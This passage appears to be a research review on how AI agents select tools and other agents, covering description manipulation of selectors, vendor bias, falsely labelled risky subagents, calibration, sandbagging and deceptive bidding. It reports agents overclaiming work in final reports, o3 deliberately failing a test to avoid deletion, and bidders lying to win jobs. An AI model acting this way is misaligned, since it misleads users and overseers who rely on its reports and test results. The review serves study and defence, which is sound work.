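If one of five services got 60% of the picks and the others 10% each, δ would be ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the picks would have to move to make the shares equal. Averaged over all jobs, the bias towards particular services ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 across the models. The bias towards particular positions ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek's model.

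Most of the models favoured the same services, so if one model doesn't choose a provider, the others may not either. The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the requests. But together, all seven features that the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation, so much of what drives these preferences is still unknown.

Order matters most when the listings give no other reason to choose. In Wang's experiment, nano's 72-point gap fell to 47 points when the two descriptions were equivalent but worded differently, and to zero when only one tool covered the right region. Breaking a tie by position doesn't hurt the lawyer if the candidates really are equal, but it makes the top of the list worth paying for.

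In a live market, an assistant's choice can depend on which business answers first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' assistants search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay for one. A customer's score is the value of having every requirement met, minus the price. Every model accepted early offers so readily that speed of response had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. This preference was a mistake because the score gave no credit for speed, although a real customer in a hurry might want a fast response.

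When the assistants saw 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to reason very little, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then took one of the first offers to arrive. When the researchers gave the assistants the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. That is encouraging for the planner if the registry's short list is good, but the similarity experiments show that a provider can corrupt that list too.

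None of the experiments on wording or order included the strongest models of late 2026. Blankenstein and colleagues found noticeably less bias in larger models than in smaller ones, so the effects may be weaker in those models, though the result for o4-mini is a reason not to count on that.

### Defences against wording

One defence is to rewrite every description in a neutral style before the selector reads it. Sneh and colleagues had each selector's own model do the rewriting. The table shows how often the selector picked the promoted tool from a set of five, so a fair share would be 20%. The "after adapting" column shows the rate when the attacker had practised against a selector that used the defence.

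| Selector | Optimised listing | Same, paraphrased | Paraphrased, after adapting | Fixed boasts | Fixed boasts, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 89.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 38.1% | 20.4% |
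| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 61.2% | 32.7% |

Paraphrasing removes most of the benefit of a crude boast. It works less well on the optimised listings, perhaps because their slant is part of what they claim, which rewording preserves. Against Llama and Qwen, the attacker who had adapted to the defence did as well as with no defence. Paraphrasing also can't correct a false statement, since the model doing the rewriting has no more information about the tool than the selector does.

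Sneh and colleagues also tried to filter out manipulative listings by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. This failed because the attacker's descriptions were on average less surprising than the originals, and the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely. Adding description length to the filter separated the groups better, but a provider could presumably learn to write shorter descriptions.

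Changing the format looks more promising when a choice depends on a number. Wang moved capabilities and limits out of the prose into separate labelled fields and removed the praise. Nano then picked the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. The fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of the praise, since nano already chose correctly 84% of the time when the prose contained no praise. For mini, only removing the praise helped. Wang did not test whether the fields' contents were true, and a provider can type a false limit into a field as easily as into a sentence.

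In Wang's exploratory tests, warning the models that some tools came from commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A "Sponsored" label had more effect, cutting the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models, but someone has to know which listings to label.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a lottery in which a small model keeps every candidate on the short list that it judges able to do the job, and software then picks one at random. In their tests, 99.6% of the services the model kept were suitable, and it kept 88.6% of the suitable ones. Position and praise don't affect a random draw, so it is fair to equally good providers. But it serves the lawyer badly when the candidates differ in quality. A draw between an agent that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time gives a correct review 77.5% of the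 time. An agent can also get into the draw by falsely claiming that it can do the job.

### Preference for the same vendor

A selector that sees an agent's name might favour its own model family even if every description were neutral. Evidence from models that grade finished work is mixed. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models graded complaint-handling dialogues, and each showed its largest preference for dialogues by its own family. The effect was strong in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and small in GPT-5. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models graded cybersecurity plans after the researchers had switched the authors' names. Putting the grader's own name on a plan changed its score by 0.0 on average. Both results could be right if models favour text that resembles their own and the name attached to it has little effect on their grades. Grading also differs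 from hiring, where the selector often has little information except the name.

In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of eleven models from seven vendors a set of tasks and the option of handing parts to any of the other ten. They compared how often a model chose another from its own vendor with how often it would have done so by choosing at random. For example, if a model's vendor has three models in the pool, the random rate is 20%, because two of the ten models it can choose are from that vendor.

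| Orchestrator | Same-vendor choices, relative to chance | Hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.65 times | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.85 times | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.53 times | 594 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.48 times | 594 |
| Anthropic's models | About equal | Not stated |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.70 times | Not stated |

The most striking ratio is based on 52 hand-offs and the next on 27. A model could hand off up to ten parts of one task, so some of those choices may have repeated a single decision. The two ratios near 1.5 are better supported.

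Even a reliable ratio wouldn't establish bias, because Gao, Wang and colleagues didn't switch the names in this experiment, and a model that chose its own family may have chosen well. To show bias, they would have to compare the same-vendor choices with how well the chosen models performed, or repeat the experiment with the labels exchanged. Orchestrators from every other vendor also sent a disproportionate share of their work to Anthropic's and Google's models. This can't be self-preference, but it might reflect quality, reputation or both.

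In the same experiment, models chose poorly when they had only names. Gao, Wang and colleagues counted a hand-off as correct if it went to the agent with the best pass rate, in earlier trial tasks, on the skill the work needed. Orchestrators given only a list of names were correct 14.2% of the time, while random picking from ten agents would be correct about 10% of the time. Orchestrators that could look up measured pass rates were correct 29.5% of the time.

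Those percentages don't show that the models delegated less often when profiles were available on demand. About 48 of 339 hand-offs were correct with names alone, compared with about 36 of 122 with profiles on demand. The percentage rose because bad hand-offs fell from about 291 to 86, not because the models made more good ones. Average performance on the tasks hardly changed, in part because the models delegated so rarely.

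How the orchestrator received the information also mattered. When the researchers put the measured pass rates into its instructions at the start, as well as offering them for lookup, it chose correctly only 20.8% of the time. They suggest that a list supplied in advance encourages a model to match on names instead of reading the profiles. With profiles compiled from public sources, including vendors' own accounts of their models, it chose correctly just 7.5% of the time, less often than with no profiles. One person compiled those profiles, so the figure may reflect that set more than vendors' claims in general.

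### False labels and risky subagents

Preferring a familiar name is more dangerous when the name is false. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents TrustFork, a test in which an orchestrator has four subagents. One has a private instruction that may lead it to overlook a danger, carry out an attack or try to gain control of the job. The other three work for the user. In some tasks, the orchestrator sees false labels for a subagent's model, its capability tier or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own family. The researchers ran 1,890 tasks with eight orchestrator models and three harnesses (the software that runs an orchestrator and passes messages between it and its subagents).

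The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. Later steps stopped many of these answers, so the effect on the final action was smaller. The risky answer determined the action in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels.

Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to the labels. But in the examples they print, the set of models behind the labels also changes, so part of the increase could come from the different models. A cleaner test would keep all four subagents the same and change only one word in the list.

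When another subagent contradicted the risky answer, orchestrators still acted on the risky answer in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and harness (range 48.0% to 100%). This figure covers tasks with true, false and hidden labels, so it measures how often orchestrators stick with a subagent despite contradiction, not how much brand names sway them. It also excludes tasks where no contradicting evidence appeared. Those made up 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator could consult as few subagents as it liked, and 48.8% when it had to consult all four.

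After a correction by a subagent from the same family, the orchestrator still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% when it came afterwards. The lawyer's planner would therefore do well to get a second opinion from an unrelated agent before it acts.

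Mao and colleagues tested hiding the labels with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. Across three harnesses and eight measures of failure, 20 of the 24 results improved. The orchestrator detected risks more often and revised its decisions more readily. But the score for harm at the end of the task got slightly worse in two of the three harnesses, so hiding the labels improved the orchestrator's decision-making more clearly than it improved the outcome. It also raised the average task time under one harness from 153 seconds to 270. Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine made final harm worse in all three harnesses, probably because a verified label is easier to trust but doesn't show that the agent is safe.

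### When a brand is fair evidence

A selector that ignored names entirely would lose useful information. If a vendor's earlier agents have reviewed contracts well, its new one will probably be better than average too, and the selector should prefer it when it has nothing else to go on. The selector goes wrong if it gives the name too much weight or doesn't reduce that weight as better evidence comes in.

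Suppose the planner expects an agent from a known vendor to be right 90% of the time and one from an unknown vendor 70%. It treats each expectation as worth ten observed reviews. It then tries both agents on 40 old contracts, and the known vendor's agent gets 30 right while the other gets 36. Combining expectation and trial gives

known vendor: (9 + 30) / (10 + 40) = 78%

unknown vendor: (7 + 36) / (10 + 40) = 86%

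The planner was right to start with the known vendor and should now switch. A second planner that treated each name as worth 1,000 reviews would still expect about 89% from the known vendor and 71% from the other after the same trial, so the trial would have been a waste of money. Both planners respond to the brand, but only the second is biased in a way that hurts the lawyer. In TrustFork, some orchestrators kept a subagent in charge after another subagent had exposed its mistake. They look more like the second planner, although a model can also keep its first choice for reasons unrelated to the name.

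A brand name is also useful evidence only if it is genuine and relevant. Faghih and colleagues found that when a tool's description credited it to Google, GPT-4.1 used it 1.4 times as much as an otherwise identical tool. Google's tools may well be better than average, but anyone can claim in a description that Google made their tool. And a vendor's reputation for writing software is little evidence to the lawyer of how well its agent handles indemnification clauses.

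A model can pick a service more often just because the service appeared often in its training text. Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small Qwen model extra training on text full of one service's listing, with no evidence that the service was any good. Its share of the model's picks rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% that an equal split would give it. Large vendors' names presumably appear more often than small ones' in the text that models learn from, so some of the trust in large vendors could also come from exposure.

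A developer can test whether a selector favours a brand or only relies on names when it lacks performance evidence. The test is to give the selector real performance records and then swap the names on them. A selector that favours the brand will follow the name, while one that was using the name in place of evidence will follow the records. In everyday use, the planner can let a vendor's reputation help decide which agents to try first, then have someone grade the agents' trial reviews with the names removed.

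## Honest error, exaggeration and lying about ability

When an agent performs worse than described, the right response depends on why the description is wrong. A provider that made an honest mistake will usually correct it after seeing the results, but one that lied will keep lying as long as it benefits. The description may also have been accurate until the provider changed the underlying model, in which case the agent needs a new test.

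### What a capability claim contains

A checkable capability claim includes the class of tasks, the conditions, the success rate, the date and the evidence. A full claim might read: "Given the whole text of an English supply contract of up to 40 pages, version 3.2 of this agent summarises the indemnification clauses correctly 90% of the time. Two outside lawyers graded 200 of its summaries in September 2026."

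A provider that leaves out part of a claim can more easily excuse a failure. Without the task class, for example, it can blame any failure on an unusual contract. The evidence also shows how uncertain the success rate is, since 180 correct summaries out of 200 are compatible with a true rate between about 86% and 94%. Most agent cards give little more than the task class, so it is hard to say what result would prove them wrong.

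Conditions are easy to overlook because a model often doesn't know which ones it is running under. A chatbot can't keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow if nothing will run it again before the user's next message. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests that invite such promises. Without suitable tools or any information about their set-up, four small open models promised something they couldn't do or falsely said they had done it in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling the small models a few facts about their set-up nearly halved their failures. Stricter instructions removed most of the failures but also made the models refuse more requests they could have handled.

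### How a claim can be false

Let p be the agent's true success rate, b the rate the speaker believes and s the rate the speaker states. The table gives an example of each type of false claim.

| Type | Stated (s) | Believed (b) | True (p) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere overconfidence | 90% | 90% | 70% | Compare past forecasts with results and correct for the difference |
| Puffery | "Outstanding" | Anything | Anything | Ask for a number, or ignore the praise |
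| Lie | 90% | 70% | 70% | Check claims, and make a false one cost more than it earns |
| Stale claim | 90% | 90% | 70% now, 90% when tested | Put a date and version on the claim, and retest after updates |
| Sincere understatement | 70% | 70% | 90% | Compare past forecasts with results and correct for the difference |
| Sandbagging (deliberate understatement) | 70% | 90% | 90% | Remove the reason to hide ability, and test in ways that are hard to fake |

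One claim can combine dishonesty and error:

s − p = (s − b) + (b − p)

Suppose a provider believes its agent is right 75% of the time but advertises 90%, and the true rate is 60%. The provider has exaggerated by 15 points and misjudged the agent by another 15. Showing the provider the agent's results would correct the misjudgment but not the exaggeration. A lie is a claim that the speaker believes is false but wants the listener to believe, so it can turn out to be true by accident.

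Puffery is praise too vague to test, such as "industry-leading". The law often tolerates it because sensible buyers are supposed to ignore it. Faghih and colleagues' test of boastful tool descriptions showed that language models don't. Puffery can therefore affect an AI's choice as a lie would, even though it contains nothing a customer could disprove.

A claim about an agent's ability can become much less accurate when the agent's model changes. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports early tests of coding agents that rebuilt programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 65.1% on the hidden tests and its successor, Opus 5, reached 96.8%. GPT-5.5 averaged 60.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 82.0%. The set-ups differed, so the newer models may not account for all of the improvement. A provider that switched to the newer model without updating its agent's card would have been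 understating the agent's ability. If an update made the agent worse at some job, an unchanged card would overstate its ability.

Corrections can also become outdated. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own finished work by an average of 20 points, but Opus 5 mostly underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. A selector that had learned to subtract 20 points from a Claude model's self-assessment would have made Opus 5's error worse.

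To tell a lie from a mistake, we need to know whose belief counts. The provider normally makes the claims on an agent card, so what matters is what its staff knew. When a selector asks an agent how sure it is, the model produces the answer but may be repeating a claim from its prompt. If that claim is false, the belief that counts is that of the person who wrote the prompt. For a model, "belief" can mean the chance of success that best fits its decisions, which researchers can estimate by letting it accept or refuse jobs.

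A selector usually sees only the claim and the results. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided the question of intent by comparing agents' final reports with their logs. They gave twelve models file-review jobs. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

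In *CURA* (2026), one computer-use agent was right 80.7% of the time when it reported a task done, and a weaker agent was right 44.9% of the time. The stronger agent never admitted failure, although it failed 71 of the 361 tasks, while the weaker one admitted failure 142 times. These reports are claims about work done rather than ability, but a selector that calculates success rates from agents' own reports will include their errors.

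### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated chances and actual success rates. Discrimination is the ability to give higher chances to tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail. Suppose two agents each review 60 contracts and do equally well, but make different forecasts.

| Contracts (20 of each) | Agent A's forecast | Agent B's forecast | Actual success |
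|---|---|---|---|
| Short, standard terms | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| Long | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Heavily amended | 75% | 50% | 20% |

A ranks the three kinds correctly but overstates its chances on every one. Its forecasts are too high by 15, 35 and 55 points, so its expected calibration error, the average size of the gap, is 0.35. B's error is zero, because it forecasts 50% and succeeds half the time. But B's forecasts don't help anyone decide which contracts to give it.

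The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A has 30 successes and 30 failures, which make 900 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 576 pairs and the two forecasts tie in 228, so A's AUROC is (576 + 114) / 900 ≈ 0.77. B's is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.25. If the selector learned from past results to read A's 95%, 85% and 75% as 80%, 50% and 20%, A's score would improve to 0.19 while its ranking stayed the same. No such conversion could improve B's forecasts. (A payment rule based on the same score can also reward honest forecasts.)

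### How well agents judge themselves

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before trying them. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would pass. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

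Barkan and colleagues also offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks that gave the model an even chance of success. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract on average, and a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts, and its earnings stayed near zero. The models' choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated. This suggests that their overconfidence was sincere, because they acted on their forecasts and earned less as a result.

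Claude Sonnet 3.5 is a less clear case. It learned to decline about half the contracts, which raised its earnings, but its forecasts fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. The same pattern would appear if the model stated more confidence than it acted on.

The gap between predicted and actual success is larger on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult software repairs, then asked a second agent built on the same model to judge each repair. The Gemini 3 Pro judge predicted a 77% success rate, but the true rate was 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% when the true rate was 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%. The judges were also barely better than chance at distinguishing successful repairs from failed ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58.

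Agents that had seen only the task and the existing code did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, though the differences could be chance. One agent estimated in advance that a repair had a 45% chance of success, because it might not find the name of a setting. Once there was a plausible repair, the judge raised the estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. Consulting several models didn't help either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before work began on whether a repair would pass, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

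*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares forecasts with results on two sets of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each forecast in the table is the actual success rate plus the reported gap, which ranged from 13 to 41 points.

| Model | Easier set: actual | Easier set: forecast | Harder set: actual | Harder set: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | About 86% | 62.3% | About 77% |
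| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | About 77% | 31.5% | About 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | About 80% | 21.6% | About 63% |

Qwen, the weakest of the three, forecast a higher success rate than Tmax did on both sets. A selector that relied on these forecasts would therefore have chosen the worse model, even if both forecasts were honest. Forecasts can be even more misleading on a single task. GLM and Qwen both forecast 88% on a task that involved setting up secure connections, but GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

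It is unclear whether agents become more realistic about their chances of success as they work. On long software tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, confidence usually fell. With Claude Opus 4.5, it dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true success rate of 27%. It fell about as much on successful repairs as on failed ones. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models that controlled a physical or simulated body at first forecast near-complete success. Their forecasts fell as they worked but were still too high at the end. The results may conflict because Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned another agent that had read the work so far.

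More reasoning doesn't seem to help. Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models forecast no better than other models, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that reasoning had almost no effect on overconfidence.

Even accurate self-assessments don't guarantee a good choice. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a company in which a router sent each contract to one of several reviewing agents. Only one agent could read the company policy needed to judge the decisive clause. That agent caught the problem in 84.1% of its reviews but received only 37.9% of the work. A generalist received 57.1% of the work and caught the problem in 35.4% of its reviews. The generalist's ratings of itself were close to its measured ability on average, so overclaiming doesn't explain most of the bad choices.

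### Teaching a model its limits

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state its chance of eventual success at every step of a text-based household game. The training rewarded forecasts that matched the outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks.

Much of the improvement came from the agent learning how often it failed. Its average forecast of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. It improved less at separating successful attempts from failed ones, with AUROC rising from 0.69 over the first three steps to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent got better at recognising tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent with this training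 might warn the lawyer that heavily amended contracts are risky, yet fail to notice that one summary is wrong.

An easier remedy is to change the judging agent's instructions. When Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. However, GPT's confidence fell equally on good and bad repairs, and simply rescaling its original forecasts reduced the error to 0.01. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more on bad repairs, which may mean they got better at telling bad repairs from good ones, but the sample was too small to be sure.

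The selector can also make the correction itself. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026) treats an agent's self-rating as weak initial evidence, so that observed results soon outweigh it. This works for honest error because the agent has no reason to change its behaviour when the selector discounts its claims, whereas a liar could respond by claiming more.

### Sandbagging

In AI research, sandbagging usually means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then submitted failing answers instead. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that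 there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. The hidden note gave o3 a motive, so that case doesn't show that models sandbag without one.

An agent looking for work normally gains by scoring well. Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low, makes sense when a high score has drawbacks, such as tighter restrictions or harder jobs for the same pay.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains one way to catch deliberate underperformance, which comes from tests for faked memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries, so it suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. But small models told to do badly didn't behave this way. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B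 chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%, whatever the question. A model that picks by position scores near chance, so its score looks the same as that of a model that doesn't know the answers.

Asking the model whether it sandbagged is no better. In *Did you lie?* (2026), ordinary Llama models with no known sandbagging habits answered 11 questions about whether they sandbagged. The 70-billion-parameter model wrongly said yes to 3 and the 8-billion-parameter model to 6. Researchers have also built detectors that read a model's internal activity, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that these vary from model to model and perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

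Poor self-knowledge makes sandbagging harder to hide, as Barkan and colleagues point out. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions, estimates that it can answer 90, and aims to score 45 to look mediocre. It tries 50 questions, expecting to get 45 right. If it can't predict which ones it will get right, it gets about 30, and the unexpectedly low score may reveal the sandbagging. Training models to judge their abilities more accurately helps honest agents, but it would also help dishonest ones hit their target scores.

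### Hard cases

Suppose a developer trains a model to sound confident because users rate confident answers more highly. The model is lying if the training changed its words but not its decisions. For example, it might claim a 95% chance of being right but turn down bets that make sense to refuse only if the chance is much lower. If it takes those bets and loses, it is sincerely overconfident.

Hathidara found a hint of such a split in the untrained model. In all three test environments, how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next words predicted its success better than its stated confidence did. Its computations therefore contained information about its chances that its stated confidence left out. This doesn't prove the model was lying, because it may have been unable to report that information. But a developer that knows its training inflates the model's claims, and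 uses those claims to sell the model, is misleading buyers whatever the model believes.

In another case, a provider writes "you are 98% accurate" in its agent's prompt, and the agent repeats the figure to the planner. If the figure is false and the agent has no other information, the agent could not have known. The provider has lied if it knew the figure was false, and has been reckless if it never measured the rate. The agent no longer has this excuse if it can also see a log showing that it failed nine of its last thirty jobs. Smyth and colleagues count a report as overclaiming when it contradicts evidence in the agent's own context, and the same test would fit here.

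The planner may then pass the figure on to the lawyer. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The lawyer could see the 98% on the card, in the agent's answer and in the planner's recommendation, and mistake one provider's invention for three independent opinions. Attaching the claim's origin and evidence each time it is repeated would prevent this.

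To avoid long jobs, an agent might also say that it can't review heavily amended contracts when it can. This is as much a lie as exaggerating its ability. It isn't lying if it truthfully says that it is busy or would rather not do the job. But the planner will struggle to tell a lazy agent from a modest one like Opus 5, or from one whose instructions make it refuse too much, as in Tang and colleagues' test. The planner can try the agent on an old contract with known answers, then see whether its performance changes when the long job pays more. If the agent fails at the lower pay but succeeds at the higher pay, it was able to do the work all along.

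## How competition to be chosen can reward deception

Competition for work can make false claims of ability more common even if no provider sets out to lie. The argument has four premises:

1. Candidates differ in how favourably they present themselves.
2. Presentation affects which candidates selectors choose, whatever their ability.
3. Designs that win work survive and spread more than designs that lose it.
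4. Checks are too weak to cancel what misleading candidates gain.

If all four are true, misleading presentation spreads. A provider might try ten descriptions of its contract-review agent, keep whichever brings in the most work, and never notice that it overstates what the agent can do.

Providers write their own agent cards, so presentation is bound to vary, and selectors respond to it. In Faghih and colleagues' test, adding one boastful sentence to a tool's description led GPT-4.1 to use it about 7.5 times as much as an otherwise identical tool. Whether competition rewards deception therefore depends mostly on whether winning designs spread and whether anyone checks their claims, which varies from market to market. Competition can also spread honest evidence, since more providers would publish genuine test results if selectors preferred candidates that had them.

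### A worked example

Suppose 10% of the contract-review agents in a registry have inflated descriptions and the other 90% have honest ones. All the agents are equally good, but selectors pick an agent with an inflated description twice as often as one with an honest description. After each round, providers replace their agents so that each kind's share of the registry matches the share of jobs it won in that round.

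The ratio of inflated to honest agents starts at 1 to 9 and doubles every round. After five rounds it is 32 to 9, so inflated agents make up 32/41, or about 78%, of the registry.

Now suppose that inflated agents lose a fraction d of their wins because someone detects their false claims. The ratio is then multiplied by 2(1 − d) each round, so it shrinks if d is greater than one half.

| Inflated wins lost to detection | Inflated share at start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
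|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 30% | 10% | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 4% |

If selectors pick inflated agents w times as often as honest ones, detection has to remove more than 1 − 1/w of the inflated wins to leave inflated agents with fewer wins than honest ones. With a ratio of 7.5, that is about 87%. Catching two thirds of false claims would be far too little at that ratio, though it would be more than enough if inflated claims only doubled an agent's chances. Checks can be less frequent if a provider that is caught loses more than the one job.

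When every provider inflates its description, none gains an advantage over the others. But a provider that went back to describing itself honestly would win only half as much work as each of its rivals, so none has a reason to stop first, even if they would all prefer a market without inflated claims.

The example assumes that copies are exact. In practice, a developer or a model often rewrites a design while copying it, and the rewriting can add exaggeration of its own. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, separates the two effects with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

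change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average change between original and copy

Here z is the trait of interest, f is the number of copies a design leaves and f̄ is the average of f. The covariance measures the extent to which designs with more of the trait leave more copies. If z is 1 for an inflated agent and 0 for an honest one, the covariance term in the first round is 0.1 × 0.9 × (2 − 1) / 1.1 ≈ 0.08, which is the rise from 10% to 18%. The last term is zero in this example, but it can be large when a language model copies the designs.

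### Four routes from winning to spreading

A developer can train a model to write more like those of its pitches that customers chose. Any exaggeration in those pitches can then turn up in everything the model writes, including pitches for other products.

An agent can also revise its own instructions after losing a job, by working out what went wrong and writing a new strategy. This doesn't require a population of competing agents, and it can happen within minutes.

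Developers adopt what sells, either by testing several versions of a listing or by imitating a successful rival. Sneh and colleagues did a version of this when they automated the rewriting of tool listings.

Owners remove agents that lose money and replace them with copies of those that earn it. This works even if nobody knows why those agents succeed.

### Agents that rewrite their own strategy

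*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested self-revision in a simulated market called the Bidding Arena. In each of its 50 scenarios, two bidders compete for a client's job, and each has a private profile listing its real skills, prices and schedule. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder is a junior developer who charges $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other is a senior architect who can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. An honest bid from either one has to admit that it misses the deadline or the budget.

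GPT-4o plays the client, which sees only what the bidders write. It also plays an auditor, which compares the bidders' statements with their private profiles and counts the false claims. In the simplest version, each bidder sends one proposal. Some bidders are allowed to misrepresent themselves, while others are told only to highlight their strengths and persuade the client. Even without permission to misrepresent themselves, each of the six models made at least one false claim in at least 84% of its sessions.

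Ying and colleagues then let one bidder revise its strategy. After a five-round session, the bidder learned whether it had won and rewrote its own instructions once. They prompted it to analyse the result and do better next time, without mentioning honesty or lying. The table shows the results for bidders without permission to lie.

| Model | Win rate, before and after | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
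|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 |

With permission to lie, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56%.

These results show that the models lied readily and that revision didn't make them more honest. They are weaker evidence that lying won the extra jobs. Win rates rose at least fourfold, while false claims rose by only 3% to 16%. When Qwen had permission to lie, its false claims fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82 per session. The revised agents may have chosen their lies better or just become more persuasive.

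The starting win rates are also surprisingly low. Two bidders compete for each job, so their win rates should average 50%, but with one proposal each, no model won more than 12% of its sessions in either position. Ying and colleagues don't explain what happened in the other sessions. Winning 56% of two-way contests is only slightly better than chance, so the rise from 12% may exaggerate how much the revision helped.

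There is less doubt that the bidders were lying rather than overconfident, because their prompts stated their true abilities. In a smaller test with three models, strategy notes showed that Gemini deliberately chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When asked to assess their own statements, the agents identified every deception that the auditor had found, but after a revision prompt that encouraged deception, Gemini and Qwen admitted only about 70% of them. Some agents also made excuses. Kimi described its misleading statements as bluffing, which it called normal in bargaining.

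### Honest strategies and new jobs

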